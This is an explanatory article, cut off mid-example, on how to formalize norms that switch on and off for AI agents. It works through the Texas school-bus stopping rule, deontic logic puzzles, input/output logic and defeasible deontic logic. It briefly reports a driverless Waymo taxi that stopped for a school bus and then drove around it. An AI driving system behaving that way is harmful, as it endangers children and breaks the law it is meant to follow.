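# Formalizing norms that switch on and off as an agent's situation changes

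## What must be specified for a norm that holds only in some situations?

A norm is a rule that makes an action or a state of affairs obligatory, forbidden or permitted for someone. Many norms apply only for a limited time or under certain conditions. A hotel clerk may refund a booking until the guest checks in. A driver must stay stopped while a school bus flashes its red lights. People mostly follow such rules without spelling out when they start and stop, but a computer program needs the start, the end and the exceptions stated explicitly. Whether an AI agent (a program that chooses and carries out actions on its own) can apply such norms reliably therefore depends first on what their written form contains.

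### The parts of the school-bus rule

Section 545.066 of the Texas *Transportation Code* governs drivers who meet a stopped school bus. It is short but contains nearly everything that makes conditional norms hard to formalize.

| Part of the norm | Wording of section 545.066 |
|---|---|
| Addressee | "An operator on a highway" |
| Activation condition: what must become true for the norm to start binding | The operator is "approaching from either direction a school bus"; the bus has "stopped on the highway to receive or discharge a student"; and it "is operating a visual signal as required by Section 547.701" |
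| Required conduct | The operator "shall stop before reaching the school bus" and afterwards "may not proceed" |
| Termination conditions: any one of them ends the norm | Motion: "the school bus resumes motion". Gesture: "the operator is signaled by the bus driver to proceed". Lights: "the visual signal is no longer actuated" |
| Exception: a circumstance in which the norm does not apply although its activation condition is met | An operator on a highway with separate roadways "is not required to stop" for a bus on a different roadway |

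The required conduct has two components, and a driver can comply with one but violate the other. For example, in September 2025 a driverless Waymo taxi in Atlanta stopped for a school bus and then drove around it, according to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), an investigation notice from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator.

The termination conditions are alternatives, joined by "or". *School bus safety*, the state transport department's summary for drivers, keeps the "or". *Back-to-School Traffic Safety* (2020), a training leaflet from the Texas Department of Insurance, replaces it with "and", so drivers may pass only when the red lights have stopped, the stop sign has folded back, the bus has started to move and the bus driver has signaled. A program that copied the leaflet would keep a car stopped after the law allowed it to go. The alternatives also differ in whom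 they release. Every waiting driver may go once the bus moves or its lights go out, but a signal from the bus driver releases only the driver who receives it.

Under the exception's second branch, an operator on a controlled-access highway need not stop for a bus in a loading zone that is part of the highway or next to it, provided that pedestrians may not cross the roadway there. Both branches cancel the duty to stop but don't mention the ban on proceeding, so a literal encoding could imply that a driver need not stop and yet may not drive on. The sensible reading is that the exception cancels both, but the programmer has to add this.

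### Obligation, prohibition, permission and "counts as"

Deontic logic is the branch of logic that deals with notions such as duty and permission. The usual approach, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) traces back to medieval thought, takes obligation as basic and defines the other notions from it. Write O p for "it is obligatory that p", and ¬ for "not". Then:

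- p is forbidden when its opposite is obligatory: F p = O ¬p.
- p is permitted when its opposite is not obligatory: P p = ¬O ¬p.
- p is optional when neither p nor its opposite is obligatory.

"Shall stop" is an obligation, and "may not proceed" is a prohibition, meaning an obligation not to proceed. Waiting drivers gain permission to leave when the prohibition ends, because nothing in Section 545.066 then obliges them to stay. The section itself never grants this permission, and a red traffic light just beyond the bus could still oblige them to stay. O p does not imply that p happens, because people can violate obligations, as the encyclopedia entry notes. A program that keeps track of norms must therefore record what a driver ought to do separately from what the driver does.

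With this vocabulary, a first sketch of the rule for a driver d and a bus b looks like this:

Let d be a driver, b a school bus, and O "it is obligatory that". If d approaches b, b has stopped on the highway to receive or discharge a student, b's visual signal is on, and no exception covers d, then O(d stops before reaching b). After that, O ¬(d proceeds) holds until b moves, b's driver signals d, or b's visual signal is off.

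Subsection (f) of the statute defines a term instead of imposing a duty, so it does not fit this pattern. Roadways count as "separate roadways" if they are divided by a space on which vehicles may not operate, a physical barrier, or a clearly indicated dividing section built to impede traffic. A left turn lane alone does not count. Definitions like this are called constitutive, or count-as, rules. They turn a plain fact, such as the presence of a concrete barrier, into a legal fact on which a duty depends.

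A formalization must specify where each constitutive rule applies. The same chapter defines "pass" as overtaking a vehicle that is moving in the same direction and returning to the original lane, or attempting to. Section 545.066 is titled "Passing a school bus", but a stopped bus is not moving, and an oncoming car does not overtake it. A program that applied the definition to the title would therefore never classify a driver as passing a stopped school bus. The duty itself is unaffected because its operative words are "stop" and "proceed".

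Computer scientists have drawn up checklists of what a norm must contain. *Towards an Adaptive and Normative Multi-Agent System Metamodel and Language* (Viana, Lucena and Alencar, 2021) gives one for multi-agent systems, in which several autonomous programs interact. It has seven entries: addressee, activation, expiration, rewards, punishments, the deontic concept (obligation, permission or prohibition) and the state that the norm regulates. The school-bus rule fills every entry except rewards. The list has no entry for constitutive rules. It also has none for exceptions, so an engineer using it would have to include the separate-roadway clause in the activation condition.

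*LegalRuleML Core Specification Version 1.0* (Palmirani, Governatori and colleagues, 2021), an industry standard for writing legal rules in machine-readable form, covers more. It distinguishes constitutive norms from prescriptive ones, which tell people what to do, and provides for time, jurisdiction and defeasible rules. A defeasible rule holds by default but can be withdrawn when further information arrives, as the duty to stop is when the agent learns that a barrier divides the road.

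### A timeline of one bus stop

Following the norm through time requires knowing what the "visual signal" is and how it behaves. Section 547.701, which FindLaw reproduces, requires four alternately flashing red lights, two at the front and two at the rear, visible at 500 feet in normal sunlight. Many buses also have amber lights. The driver switches these on by hand, and when the entrance door opens they go off and the red lights come on automatically, as the US regulator explains in the Federal Register (2018). The Georgia Department of Driver Services' *Section 10*, from a manual for bus drivers, recommends switching on the amber lights about five to ten seconds before the stop.

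The times in this example are invented. Car A comes up behind a school bus on an undivided two-lane road in Texas, and car B approaches from the other direction. A student is waiting at the roadside.

| Time (seconds) | Event | Car A under section 545.066 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The amber lights come on; the bus is still rolling | No duty to stop |
| 8 | The bus halts with its door shut and its amber lights flashing | No duty to stop, if only the red lights count as the visual signal |
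| 10 | The door opens; the red lights come on and the stop arm swings out | The duty to stop begins |
| 14 | Car A stops behind the bus | A has met the duty to stop and may not proceed |
| 22 | Car B passes the bus without stopping | No change for A; B has violated the norm |
| 40 | The stop arm retracts; the red lights keep flashing | No change |
| 43 | The red lights go off | The prohibition ends |
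| 46 | The bus moves | No further effect |

Between 8 and 10 seconds, the bus has stopped and only the amber lights are flashing. Section 547.701 requires the bus driver to activate "all flashing warning signal lights" while the bus is coming to a halt, so one could argue that the amber lights are part of the required signal and that the duty begins at 8 seconds. But according to the insurance department's leaflet, yellow means slow down and prepare to stop, and red means stop. The timeline follows the leaflet, so the duty does not begin while only the amber lights are flashing.

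Between 40 and 43 seconds, the arm is retracted but the red lights are still on. eCFR's *Standard No. 131; School bus pedestrian safety devices*, a federal equipment rule, requires the arm to extend automatically at least whenever the red lights are on, unless the bus driver has engaged an override. So the arm can retract early only through the override or a fault. Rice (1992), then the regulator's chief counsel, told a bus manufacturer that the arm may stay out longer than the red lights stay on. The arm's retraction is not among the termination conditions, so car A has to wait until 43 seconds. Under the leaflet's "and", A would still be waiting at 46 seconds, with the lights out and the bus driving away, because nobody has waved.

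### Why a norm may not guide an agent now

The school-bus rule may give a driver no guidance at a given moment for any of four reasons: its condition is false, an exception applies, the driver has already violated it, or the legislature has repealed it. A program that labeled all four cases "inactive" would lose distinctions that later decisions depend on.

**The condition is false.** UISD, a Texas school district, tells motorists they need not stop for a broken-down school bus, though it asks them to slow down. The bus has not stopped to receive or discharge a student, so the duty to stop has not begun for anyone. A driver who passes the bus does not violate the norm and does not need an exception to it. If the bus is repaired and later picks up students with its red lights on, the duty arises for every driver who then approaches.

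**An exception applies.** Suppose that a concrete barrier runs down the middle of the road in the timeline. At 22 seconds the bus is still loading and its red lights are still flashing, so the activation condition holds for both cars. Car A must wait, but car B may drive on, only because of the barrier. If the "barrier" turns out to be a left turn lane, B has committed an offense. By contrast, a driver may pass a broken-down bus however the road is divided.

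**The driver has already violated the norm.** Once car B has passed the bus on the undivided road, B can no longer comply with the duty to stop before reaching it. The duty can no longer guide B, but violating it has consequences. The Texas Legislature set a fine of $500 to $1,250, or $1,000 to $2,000 for a further conviction if the offense was committed within five years of the previous one. If the violation causes serious bodily injury, the offense is a Class A misdemeanor. A duty to pay the fine is a contrary-to-duty obligation, one that arises because someone has violated another obligation. These obligations can form chains. For example, if B does not pay, the court may order community service. Part of the original norm may also still apply after a violation. A driver who brakes late and halts alongside the bus has failed to stop before reaching it, but can still comply with the ban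 on proceeding.

A system that judges past conduct must keep norms that the legislature has repealed or replaced, together with their dates. Before September 2021, the Texas Legislature's *Transportation Code* let bus drivers use their warning lights only at stops where students board or exit. An amendment, in force from September 1, 2021 according to Public.Law's *Tex. Transp. Code Section 547.701*, also allowed the lights at stops to hand out food or educational technology. Flashing the lights while distributing lunches in August 2021 remained a violation after the change, because the Texas Legislature's *C.S.S.B. No. 445*, a version of the amending bill, left earlier offenses under the old law.

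Legislatures can also replace only one part of a norm. The Texas Legislature's 2013 bill *relating to the penalties for illegally passing a stopped school bus* proposed raising the basic fine from $200–$1,000 to its present range without changing what drivers must do. Other norms include an end date. The duty of Texas school boards to report on missing seat belts, in section 547.701, expires on January 1, 2028, even if no one repeals it.

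### Applying a rule and classifying a situation

The timeline's entries for car A follow from the statute once someone has supplied the facts: the bus has stopped for a student, its red lights are on, no barrier divides the road, and nobody has waved. An agent on the road has to both classify the situation, by deciding whether such a description is true, and apply the rule, by working out what follows from it.

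Applying the rule can be much easier than establishing the facts, as the lunch deliveries show. A bus may lawfully stand at the roadside with its red lights flashing while its crew hands out food. By the letter of section 545.066, an approaching driver then has no duty to stop, because the bus has not stopped to receive or discharge a student. But to the driver, the bus may look exactly like one that is letting children off, and no refinement of the logic will help the driver determine why it has stopped. The broken-down bus can be just as difficult. UISD warns that children may be getting off to transfer to another vehicle, and it is debatable whether such a bus has stopped "to discharge" them.

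Constitutive rules replace some of this classification with the task of applying the rules themselves. Subsection (f) settles the case of a left turn lane, but someone still has to judge whether a worn row of plastic posts is a "clearly indicated" dividing section.

The same visible mistake can come from applying the rule wrongly or from misclassifying the situation. If car A pulls away at 30 seconds, its software may have had the wrong termination condition, or it may have had the right rule but mistaken a child's wave for the bus driver's. The first error requires a change to the encoded rule, and the second requires a change to perception. Human drivers may also break the rule intentionally. A 1997 study for Florida's education department, which the US regulator quotes in the Federal Register, concluded that many motorists did not understand the school-bus law and that many more were breaking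 it intentionally. A count of violations cannot separate these causes. A test that gives an agent a written description of the scene measures how well it applies the rule, while a test that starts from camera images measures application and classification together.

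## Why does standard deontic logic mishandle conditional duties?

Even an agent that knows every relevant fact about the bus needs a logic to derive a duty to stop now from the rule "if a bus stands ahead with its red lights on, stop." The best-known candidate is standard deontic logic, which Pigozzi and van der Torre (2017), in *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective*, credit to the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright. The logic is simple and elegant, but it fails on conditional duties, especially those that arise when another duty is violated. A few short puzzles show this failure, and logicians now test any new deontic logic on them first.

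### Obligation as truth in every ideal world

The logic uses possible worlds, which are complete descriptions of how things might be. Each world has at least one ideal alternative, a world in which everyone does what they should. O p is true at a world when p is true in all of that world's ideal alternatives. Two axioms hold under this definition:

- D: ¬(O p ∧ O ¬p). Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden, because no ideal world could contain both p and ¬p.
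- K: O(p → q) → (O p → O q). If both "if p, then q" and p hold in every ideal world, so does q.

The arrow in p → q is the logician's "if … then", so p → q is false only when p is true and q is false. It is therefore true whenever p is false, whether or not q is true.

Standard deontic logic also has an inheritance rule: if p logically implies q, then O p implies O q. Mailing a letter implies mailing it or burning it, so a duty to mail it implies a duty to mail it or burn it. Logicians usually attribute this result, known as Ross's paradox, to the word "or", but inheritance causes more serious problems in examples involving murder and fences.

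Let r stand for "a school bus stands ahead with its red lights on" and s for "the driver stops". Standard deontic logic has two ways to write the conditional duty: r → O s and O(r → s).

With r → O s, the duty O s correctly follows when r is true. But the formula is also true whenever r is false. On an empty road, "if a bus stands ahead, the driver must not stop" is therefore as true as the real rule. The formula also does not allow exceptions. Let b stand for "a barrier divides the road". Then r → O s implies (r ∧ b) → O s, so a driver on the far side of the barrier must stop too. Adding the exception as another rule, (r ∧ b) → ¬O s, would produce a contradiction whenever such a driver met a bus.

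With O(r → s), the duty to stop does not follow from the presence of the bus. The ideal worlds may contain no bus, and in those worlds r → s is true even if the driver never stops. This version also mishandles duties whose condition is forbidden. If passing the bus is forbidden, the driver never passes it in an ideal world, so "it ought to be that if the driver passes, the driver honks" and "it ought to be that if the driver passes, the driver does not honk" are both true.

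### Chisholm's four sentences

In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published a puzzle that defeats both versions. It has four sentences:

- A certain man ought to go to the assistance of his neighbours.
- It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
- If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
- He does not go.

Most readers find the sentences consistent, and none of them seems to follow from the others. A good formalization should preserve both features. It should also yield the natural conclusion that the man ought not to tell his neighbours he is coming. Write g for "he goes" and t for "he tells them". The formulas closest to the English wording lead to a contradiction:

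1. O g (he ought to go)
2. O(g → t) (it ought to be that if he goes, he tells them)
3. ¬g → O ¬t (if he does not go, he ought not to tell them)
4. ¬g (he does not go)
5. O t, from lines 1 and 2 by axiom K
6. O ¬t, from lines 3 and 4
7. Lines 5 and 6 contradict axiom D.

Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023) point out in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* that two contradictory obligations make everything obligatory in standard deontic logic. A program using this logic could therefore not isolate the conflict from its other duties.

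Writing both conditional duties in the same form removes the contradiction, but then one sentence becomes redundant.

| Duty to tell if he goes | Duty not to tell if he stays | Result |
|---|---|---|
| O(g → t) | ¬g → O ¬t | Contradiction |
| O(g → t) | O(¬g → ¬t) | O(¬g → ¬t) already follows from O g |
| g → O t | ¬g → O ¬t | g → O t already follows from ¬g |

The middle row is also defective because O t still follows, so the man who stays at home ought to tell his neighbours that he is coming.

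One repair puts "necessarily" in front of g → O t and ¬g → O ¬t. The four formulas are then consistent and independent. But O g and O ¬t are both true, so the man turns up unannounced in every ideal world. Pigozzi and van der Torre show this with a variant of the puzzle. Another repair uses separate operators for primary and secondary obligations. It needs a third operator for what to do when someone violates the secondary obligation, and another for each further level of violation.

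The school-bus rule follows the same pattern. Car B ought to stop. It ought to be that if B stops, the court does not fine B's driver. If B does not stop, the court ought to fine the driver. B does not stop. By the same steps, the court ought both to fine and not to fine the driver. Adding dates to the duties helps here, because the fine comes after the offense. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* has a similar dated case, in which someone who breaks a promise on Friday ought to apologise on Saturday.

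### The gentle murder and the white fence

Adding dates to duties does not solve Forrester's gentle murder puzzle. The puzzle assumes that you ought not to kill, but that if you kill, you ought to kill gently. Suppose you kill. Then you ought to kill gently. Killing gently implies killing, so by inheritance you ought to kill, which contradicts the duty not to.

*Contrary-to-duty obligations* (Prakken and Sergot, 1996) discusses holiday cottage regulations that have the same structure but concern states instead of acts. The cottage must have no fence, but any fence it has must be white. A white fence is a fence, so the duty to have a white one implies a duty to have one. Prakken and Sergot observe that assigning the violation and the fallback duty to different times doesn't help in such cases, because they occur at the same time. A gentle killer, for example, violates the ban on killing and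 obeys the demand for gentleness in a single act.

### Factual and deontic detachment

Detachment means deriving an unconditional obligation from a conditional one. Write O(q | p) for "q is obligatory, given p". There are two ways to detach O q:

- Factual detachment: from O(q | p) and the fact p, infer O q.
- Deontic detachment: from O(q | p) and the obligation O p, infer O q.

In Chisholm's puzzle, factual detachment yields a duty not to tell, because the man stays at home, while deontic detachment yields a duty to tell, because he ought to go. A logic that allows both without restriction therefore produces a conflict that ordinary readers do not find in the story.

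Giving up factual detachment would be drastic, because a driver who saw the red lights could never derive a duty to stop. The case for deontic detachment is mixed. Pigozzi and van der Torre take two examples from the logician David Makinson. In the first, instructions to authors require 12-point type if the text area is 25 by 15 centimetres, and references in 10-point type if the main text is in 12-point type. An author with that text area can conclude straight away that the references must be in 10-point type. In the second, John owes Peter $1,000, and Peter must write a receipt if John pays. Peter has no duty to write a receipt merely because John ought to pay.

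Makinson traces the difference to time and to who bears each duty. One author controls the whole manuscript, but the debt involves two people, one of whom must act first. The duties around a school bus are similar to those in the debt example. The bus driver ought to switch on the red lights, and if the lights are on, approaching cars must stop. With unrestricted deontic detachment, cars would have to stop even if the bus driver forgot the lights.

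### Ranking worlds instead of dividing them

Standard deontic logic sorts worlds into ideal and non-ideal, so it cannot express that some violations are worse than others. From the late 1960s, Bengt Hansson, David Lewis and others ranked worlds from better to worse instead. In their dyadic logic, so called because obligation now relates two statements, O(q | p) is true when q holds in all the best worlds where p holds. This ranking fits Chisholm's puzzle, from best to worst:

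1. The man goes and tells his neighbours.
2. He goes without telling them.
3. He stays at home and does not tell them he is coming.
4. He stays at home but tells them he is coming.

The man goes in the best world overall, tells them in the best world where he goes, and keeps quiet in the best world where he stays home, so all three norms hold without contradiction. The gentle murder works the same way, with no killing ranked above gentle killing and gentle killing above brutal killing. The ranking represents the norms well but leaves open how to apply them to the facts. The man's staying home doesn't change which worlds are best, so the unconditional duty O ¬t does not follow.

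Adding a condition may cancel a duty in this logic. O(s | r) does not imply O(s | r ∧ b), because the best worlds with a barrier may include some where the driver carries on. This allows for exceptions, but O(s | r) does not imply O(s | r ∧ it is raining) either. Parent (2026), in *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)*, calls this the strengthening problem. A duty should extend to more specific circumstances by default and lapse only when something cancels it.

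The philosopher John Horty found a stranger consequence, using two rules of etiquette: guests ought not to eat with their fingers, but they ought to if the host serves asparagus. In the best worlds overall, nobody eats with their fingers. If one of those worlds included asparagus, it would also be one of the best asparagus worlds, where guests do eat with their fingers. So none of the best worlds overall includes asparagus, which means the host ought not to serve it. Parent calls this the fallacy of the prohibited exception. The school-bus rule leads to the same problem. A duty to stop, together with permission to drive on when there is a barrier, implies that there ought to be no barrier where a bus has stopped.

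### An exception removes a duty; a violation does not

The full cottage regulations add an exception that there ought to be a fence if the cottage is close to a cliff. The same fence can therefore be forbidden or required, depending on where the cottage is.

| Location | What stands there | The duty to have no fence |
|---|---|---|
| Away from the cliff | No fence | The owner complies |
| Away from the cliff | White fence | The owner violates it but meets the fallback duty |
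| Away from the cliff | Black fence | The owner violates it and the fallback duty |
| Near the cliff | Any fence | Does not apply |

An owner whose cottage is away from the cliff improves matters by painting the fence white, but still ought to take it down. Hatschka and colleagues warn against rewriting the fallback duty as "there may be a fence if it is white", because that would lose the original duty to have no fence. In their own version, the exception for cottages by the sea cancels both the duty to have no fence and the duty to have a white one. Similarly, in the earlier timeline, a barrier exempts car B's driver from both the duty to stop and the fine.

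Nonmonotonic logics, in which new information can overturn earlier conclusions, handle exceptions well. But when applied to violations, the same technique deletes the duty not to have a fence as soon as someone builds one. Pigozzi and van der Torre call this the drowning problem. The program then has no record of the violation and no basis for recommending the fence's removal, and an agent could escape any duty by breaking it.

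### Input/output logic

Makinson and Leendert van der Torre designed input/output logic without truth values for norms, because a command such as "leave the room" is neither true nor false. The logic represents a norm as a pair (a, x), read as "if a, then x is obligatory". It takes facts as input and produces obligations as output.

Take two norms, (r, s) and (s, w), where w stands for "the driver waits". The only fact is r: the bus is there with its lights on. The simplest operation has three steps:

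1. Collect the facts and everything that follows from them logically. This includes r but not s.
2. For each norm whose condition is in that collection, take its conclusion. Only (r, s) qualifies, and its conclusion is s.
3. Add everything that follows logically from those conclusions.

The driver must stop (s). The duty to wait (w) appears once the driver has stopped and s is added to the facts. A stronger operation, reusable output, feeds s back in as if it were a fact and derives w immediately. An engineer can turn this inference, known as deontic detachment, on or off by choosing the operation.

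Another variant, basic output, handles reasoning by cases. The Texas statute applies when a bus has stopped "to receive or discharge a student". Suppose a programmer writes one norm for receiving and one for discharging, and the agent knows only that the bus is doing one or the other. The simplest operation yields no duty to stop, because neither condition is known to hold. Basic output yields the duty, because it follows in each case taken separately.

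Constrained input/output logic handles violations by finding the largest sets of norms whose output is consistent with the facts and keeping only what all those sets yield. Chisholm's norms are (⊤, g), (g, t) and (¬g, ¬t), where ⊤ is a condition that always holds. The fact is ¬g. Any set containing (⊤, g) yields g, which contradicts that fact, so (⊤, g) is excluded. The other two norms remain and yield ¬t, meaning that the man ought not to tell his neighbours he is coming. No contradiction arises, and the norms remain independent of one another.

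The cottage example is harder. Let f stand for "there is a fence", v for "the fence is white" and c for "the cottage is near the cliff". The norms are (⊤, ¬f), (f, v) and (c, f). If a fence already stands, the method drops (⊤, ¬f) whether or not the cottage is near the cliff, so it treats a violation (a fence away from the cliff) and an exception (a fence near it) alike. A program could still compute the unconstrained output and compare it with the facts, but it would then report a violation near the cliff as well. If the cottage is near the cliff and has no fence yet, (⊤, ¬f) and (c, f) conflict. One largest set of norms requires a fence and another forbids it. The sets share no useful conclusion, so the owner gets no guidance until someone adds a priority between the rules.

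### Two systems from 2025 and 2026

Parent keeps the ranking of worlds by how good they are and adds a second ranking by how normal they are, using statements such as "hosts normally do not serve asparagus". To decide whether q is obligatory given p, one compares the most normal worlds where p and q are both true with the most normal worlds where p is true and q is false. The duty holds if the first group contains a world that no world in the second group matches or exceeds in goodness.

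A world's goodness depends on which obligations people violate in it, and an overridden obligation does not count. A specific obligation overrides a general one under three conditions:

- The two require incompatible things.
- The specific obligation applies in only some of the circumstances covered by the general one.
- The condition of the specific obligation is compatible with obeying the general one.

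The last condition, which Parent takes from earlier work by Tan and van der Torre, separates exceptions from contrary-to-duty obligations. The cliff rule can override the ban on fences because being near a cliff is compatible with having no fence, but the rule about white fences cannot override it because that rule applies only when there is a fence.

In the asparagus example, the general ban on eating with fingers remains, but the host may serve asparagus, and guests may ignore the ban when the host does. Guests must still put their napkins on their laps, because that is a separate duty. So the system neither prohibits the exception nor loses the general duty.

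However, Parent's definition has the odd consequence that if the guests eat with their fingers, the host ought to have served asparagus. This is because, among worlds where guests eat with their fingers, only those with asparagus contain no violation. One remedy would be to restrict obligations to things the agent controls, which Pigozzi and van der Torre describe as an option for preference-based logics in general.

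A more practical gap is that Parent's test requires a conflicting obligation, so it doesn't cover exceptions that merely permit something. Under the Texas statute, for example, a driver on the other side of a barrier "is not required to stop", but has no duty to drive on. Parent leaves such exceptions to future work, along with priorities based on the strength of obligations.

*A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning* (Piazza and Sabatini, 2025) can express the Texas exception directly because it gives each norm a condition, a conclusion and its own list of constraints that can block it. Constrained input/output logic, by contrast, applies one set of constraints to every norm. For the school-bus rule, the condition would be r, the conclusion would be s, and the barrier would be one of the constraints. Each line of a derivation records the conditions and constraints used so far, and the derivation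 is a proof only if every line respects them.

The encoder has to decide what belongs on each list, and this choice determines, norm by norm, whether a duty survives its violation. In a version of Chisholm's puzzle, a manager ought to review a budget and, if she does not, ought not to submit it. Piazza and Sabatini add a constraint that obligations must be consistent with the facts. A manager who skips the review then ought not to submit the budget, but her duty to review it holds only if one sets aside the fact that she skipped it. They omit this constraint from their double-parking example, so the ban survives its violation, and a duty to pay a fine follows from the ban and the offense together.

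The system also leaves conflicts between duties unresolved. It is credulous, meaning it accepts any obligation that belongs to at least one consistent set. For example, Plato's Euthyphro ought to prosecute his father for murder and ought not to dishonour him, but prosecuting him would dishonour him. One can prove either duty but not both together, so the proofs don't help Euthyphro choose between them.

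Neither system represents time. In the earlier timeline, car A may leave at 43 seconds, when the red lights go off. Deriving that result in either system would require an outside program to delete "the red lights are on" from the facts and rerun the derivation.

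## How does defeasible deontic logic decide which norm prevails?

Defeasible deontic logic (DDL) is a rule-based logic of obligations and permissions in which stronger rules override weaker ones. Unlike Parent's system, it can express an exception that merely permits something, and unlike Piazza and Sabatini's, it can determine which of two conflicting duties prevails. It extends the defeasible logics that Donald Nute introduced, which also cover ordinary generalizations such as "birds typically fly".

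### Facts, rules and a ranking

A DDL program, called a theory, has three parts. The facts are statements that the program treats as indisputable, such as "the red lights are on". Each rule has a label, a list of conditions, an arrow and a conclusion. The superiority relation contains entries such as n2 > n1, which means that rule n2 prevails over rule n1 if their conclusions conflict.

The arrow shows how firmly the conclusion follows:

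| Arrow | Kind of rule | Effect when the conditions hold |
|---|---|---|
| → | Strict rule | The conclusion follows without exception |
| ⇒ | Defeasible rule | The conclusion follows unless a contrary rule prevents it |
| ⇝ | Defeater | Nothing follows, but the rule can block the opposite conclusion |

Antoniou, Billington and colleagues illustrate all three kinds of rule with birds in *A Flexible Framework for Defeasible Logics*. Emus are birds (strict), birds typically fly (defeasible), and a heavy animal may be unable to fly (defeater). Being heavy casts doubt on whether an animal flies but does not prove that it can't.

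A subscript on the arrow shows what kind of conclusion the rule has. C marks a constitutive rule, which classifies facts. O and P mark regulative rules, which impose an obligation or grant a permission. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) shows why a driving program needs both kinds. Suppose cars may not proceed at a red light but may turn right if it is safe. The second norm is obviously an exception to the first to a human reader, but a program can derive this only if another rule states that turning right counts as proceeding. It also needs a rule that defines "safe".

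Here is a small theory for the school-bus rule. It covers only the duty to stop and only one kind of separate roadway.

- c1: the red lights are on →C the visual signal is on
- c2: a barrier stands between the car and the bus →C the bus is on a separate roadway
- n1: the car approaches, the bus has stopped for a student, the visual signal is on ⇒O the car stops
- n2: the bus is on a separate roadway ⇒P the car does not stop
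- n2 > n1

### When an obligation is provable

A rule is applicable when all its conditions have been proved. It is discarded when at least one condition has been refuted, which means that every way of proving that condition has been shown to fail. The expression +∂O q means that q is provable as an obligation, and −∂O q means that it has been shown that q is not provable as an obligation.

Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012), in *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic*, define when +∂O q holds. Either O q is already among the facts, or three conditions hold:

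1. The facts do not rule the obligation out. None of O ¬q, ¬O q and P ¬q is a fact.
2. At least one applicable rule makes q obligatory.
3. Every rule for ¬q is either discarded or weaker than some applicable rule for q.

In symbols, let RO[q] be the rules that make q obligatory and R[q] all the rules with conclusion q. The second and third conditions are then:

An obligation to do q prevails in defeasible deontic logic when at least one obligation rule for q is applicable and every rule for ¬q is either discarded or ranked below an applicable rule for q.

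There is one refinement. If s is a permission or a defeater, only an obligation rule t can beat it.

The rule t that beats an attacker can differ from the rule r that supports the obligation, so several rules can win together, which is called team defeat. Suppose two hotel rules require a refund, one for faulty rooms and one for floods, and two others forbid refunds, one for late requests and one for discount rates. The faulty-room rule outranks the late-request rule, and the flood rule outranks the discount rule. If all four apply, neither refund rule beats both opposing rules, but each opposing rule loses to one of them, so the clerk must give the refund.

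Some defeasible logics instead require a single rule to beat all its opponents, and in those the clerk would have no duty to pay. *Relative Expressiveness of Defeasible Logics* (2012) shows that a logic of either type can simulate the other. An engineer can therefore get either behavior from either type, but has to know which type a given prover uses.

### The school-bus rule on two roads

Car B approaches the bus from the other direction, as in the earlier timeline. The proof first covers an undivided road, then a road with a barrier.

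| Step | Undivided road | Road with a barrier |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the facts | B approaches; the bus has stopped for a student; the red lights are on | The same facts, plus the barrier |
| 2. Apply c1 | The visual signal is on | The visual signal is on |
| 3. Apply c2 | No fact or rule supports a barrier, so the logic refutes "barrier" and then "separate roadway" | The bus is on a separate roadway |
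| 4. Check n1 | Applicable | Applicable |
| 5. Check n2, the only rule against stopping | Discarded, because step 3 refuted its condition | Applicable, and no obligation rule outranks it |
| 6. Decide the obligation | +∂O stop: B must stop | −∂O stop: B has no duty to stop |
| 7. Decide the permission | −∂P ¬stop: no rule permits B to drive on | +∂P ¬stop: n2 outranks n1, so B may drive on |

In step 3, the logic refutes the barrier only because nobody has listed it. An agent that overlooks a barrier will therefore stop unnecessarily, while one that overlooks the red lights will conclude that it need not stop. The logic treats both omissions the same way, although the second is far more dangerous.

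The ranking n2 > n1 matters only in step 7. Without it, n2 would still block the duty to stop, because n1 would not outrank n2, but the theory would not positively permit driving on.

### Two kinds of permission

Those two outcomes match a distinction that Governatori and colleagues build into the logic. An action is weakly permitted if the logic cannot derive a duty to refrain from it, and strongly permitted if a rule explicitly allows it and survives all attacks. Without the ranking, driving on would be only weakly permitted.

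The distinction between weak and explicit permission matters when the rules change. Suppose a city adds a norm requiring drivers to stop for school buses even across a barrier. A weak permission disappears as soon as the new norm applies, because it was only the absence of a duty. An explicit permission such as n2 blocks the new duty until someone ranks the new norm above it.

A permission rule or a defeater can express the exception, since either can block a duty without creating the opposite one. Writing the exception as an obligation would be a mistake. Governatori and colleagues give the example of a ban on U-turns at traffic lights unless a sign permits them. If a programmer encodes the sign as "⇒O U-turn" and ranks it above the ban, every driver who sees the sign must turn around. The same mistake in n2 would forbid drivers to stop when a barrier separates them from the bus.

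### Duties that follow a violation

DDL can attach a fallback duty to the original one with the symbol ⊗, which one can read as "failing that". The result is called a reparation chain. For the school-bus rule, the conclusion of n1 becomes:

the car stops ⊗ the driver pays a fine

The logic can derive the duty to pay only after it proves the duty to stop and then finds that the car did not stop. The duty to stop still holds after the violation, because the car's failure to stop does not defeat it. When a barrier divides the road, the logic cannot prove the duty to stop, so it cannot derive the duty to pay either. DDL thus distinguishes exceptions from violations, as the white-fence puzzle requires.

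Chains also affect what counts as compliance. Governatori and colleagues consider a customer who must pay an invoice within seven days, or failing that, pay with 5% interest, or failing that, pay with 10% interest. Paying with 10% interest complies with the contract if these obligations form a single chain, but involves two violations if they are written as three separate rules.

The single chain suits a contract that accepts late payment with interest as a substitute for paying on time. It suits the school-bus rule less well, because paying the fine does not undo the offense. A separate rule, "if the driver ought to stop and does not, the driver pays a fine", keeps the violation on record.

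The formal definition can also find a violation too early, because it treats a duty as violated if its fulfillment is not among the facts. At 12 seconds in the timeline, car A is still braking, so "the car stops" is not yet a fact, and the chain would already yield a duty to pay the fine. Nothing in the rule delays this check, so the programmer has to delay it until the car has either stopped or reached the bus.

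### Two duties and no ranking

Suppose that car A is waiting behind the bus when an ambulance approaches from behind with its siren and lights on. Section 545.066 forbids A to proceed. But section 545.156 of the Texas Legislature's code tells drivers to move immediately to the right-hand edge of the road and stop there. Neither section mentions the other. If moving to the edge counts as proceeding, two applicable rules conflict:

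- n3: the car has stopped for the bus, the visual signal is on ⇒O the car does not proceed
- n4: an ambulance approaches ⇒O the car proceeds

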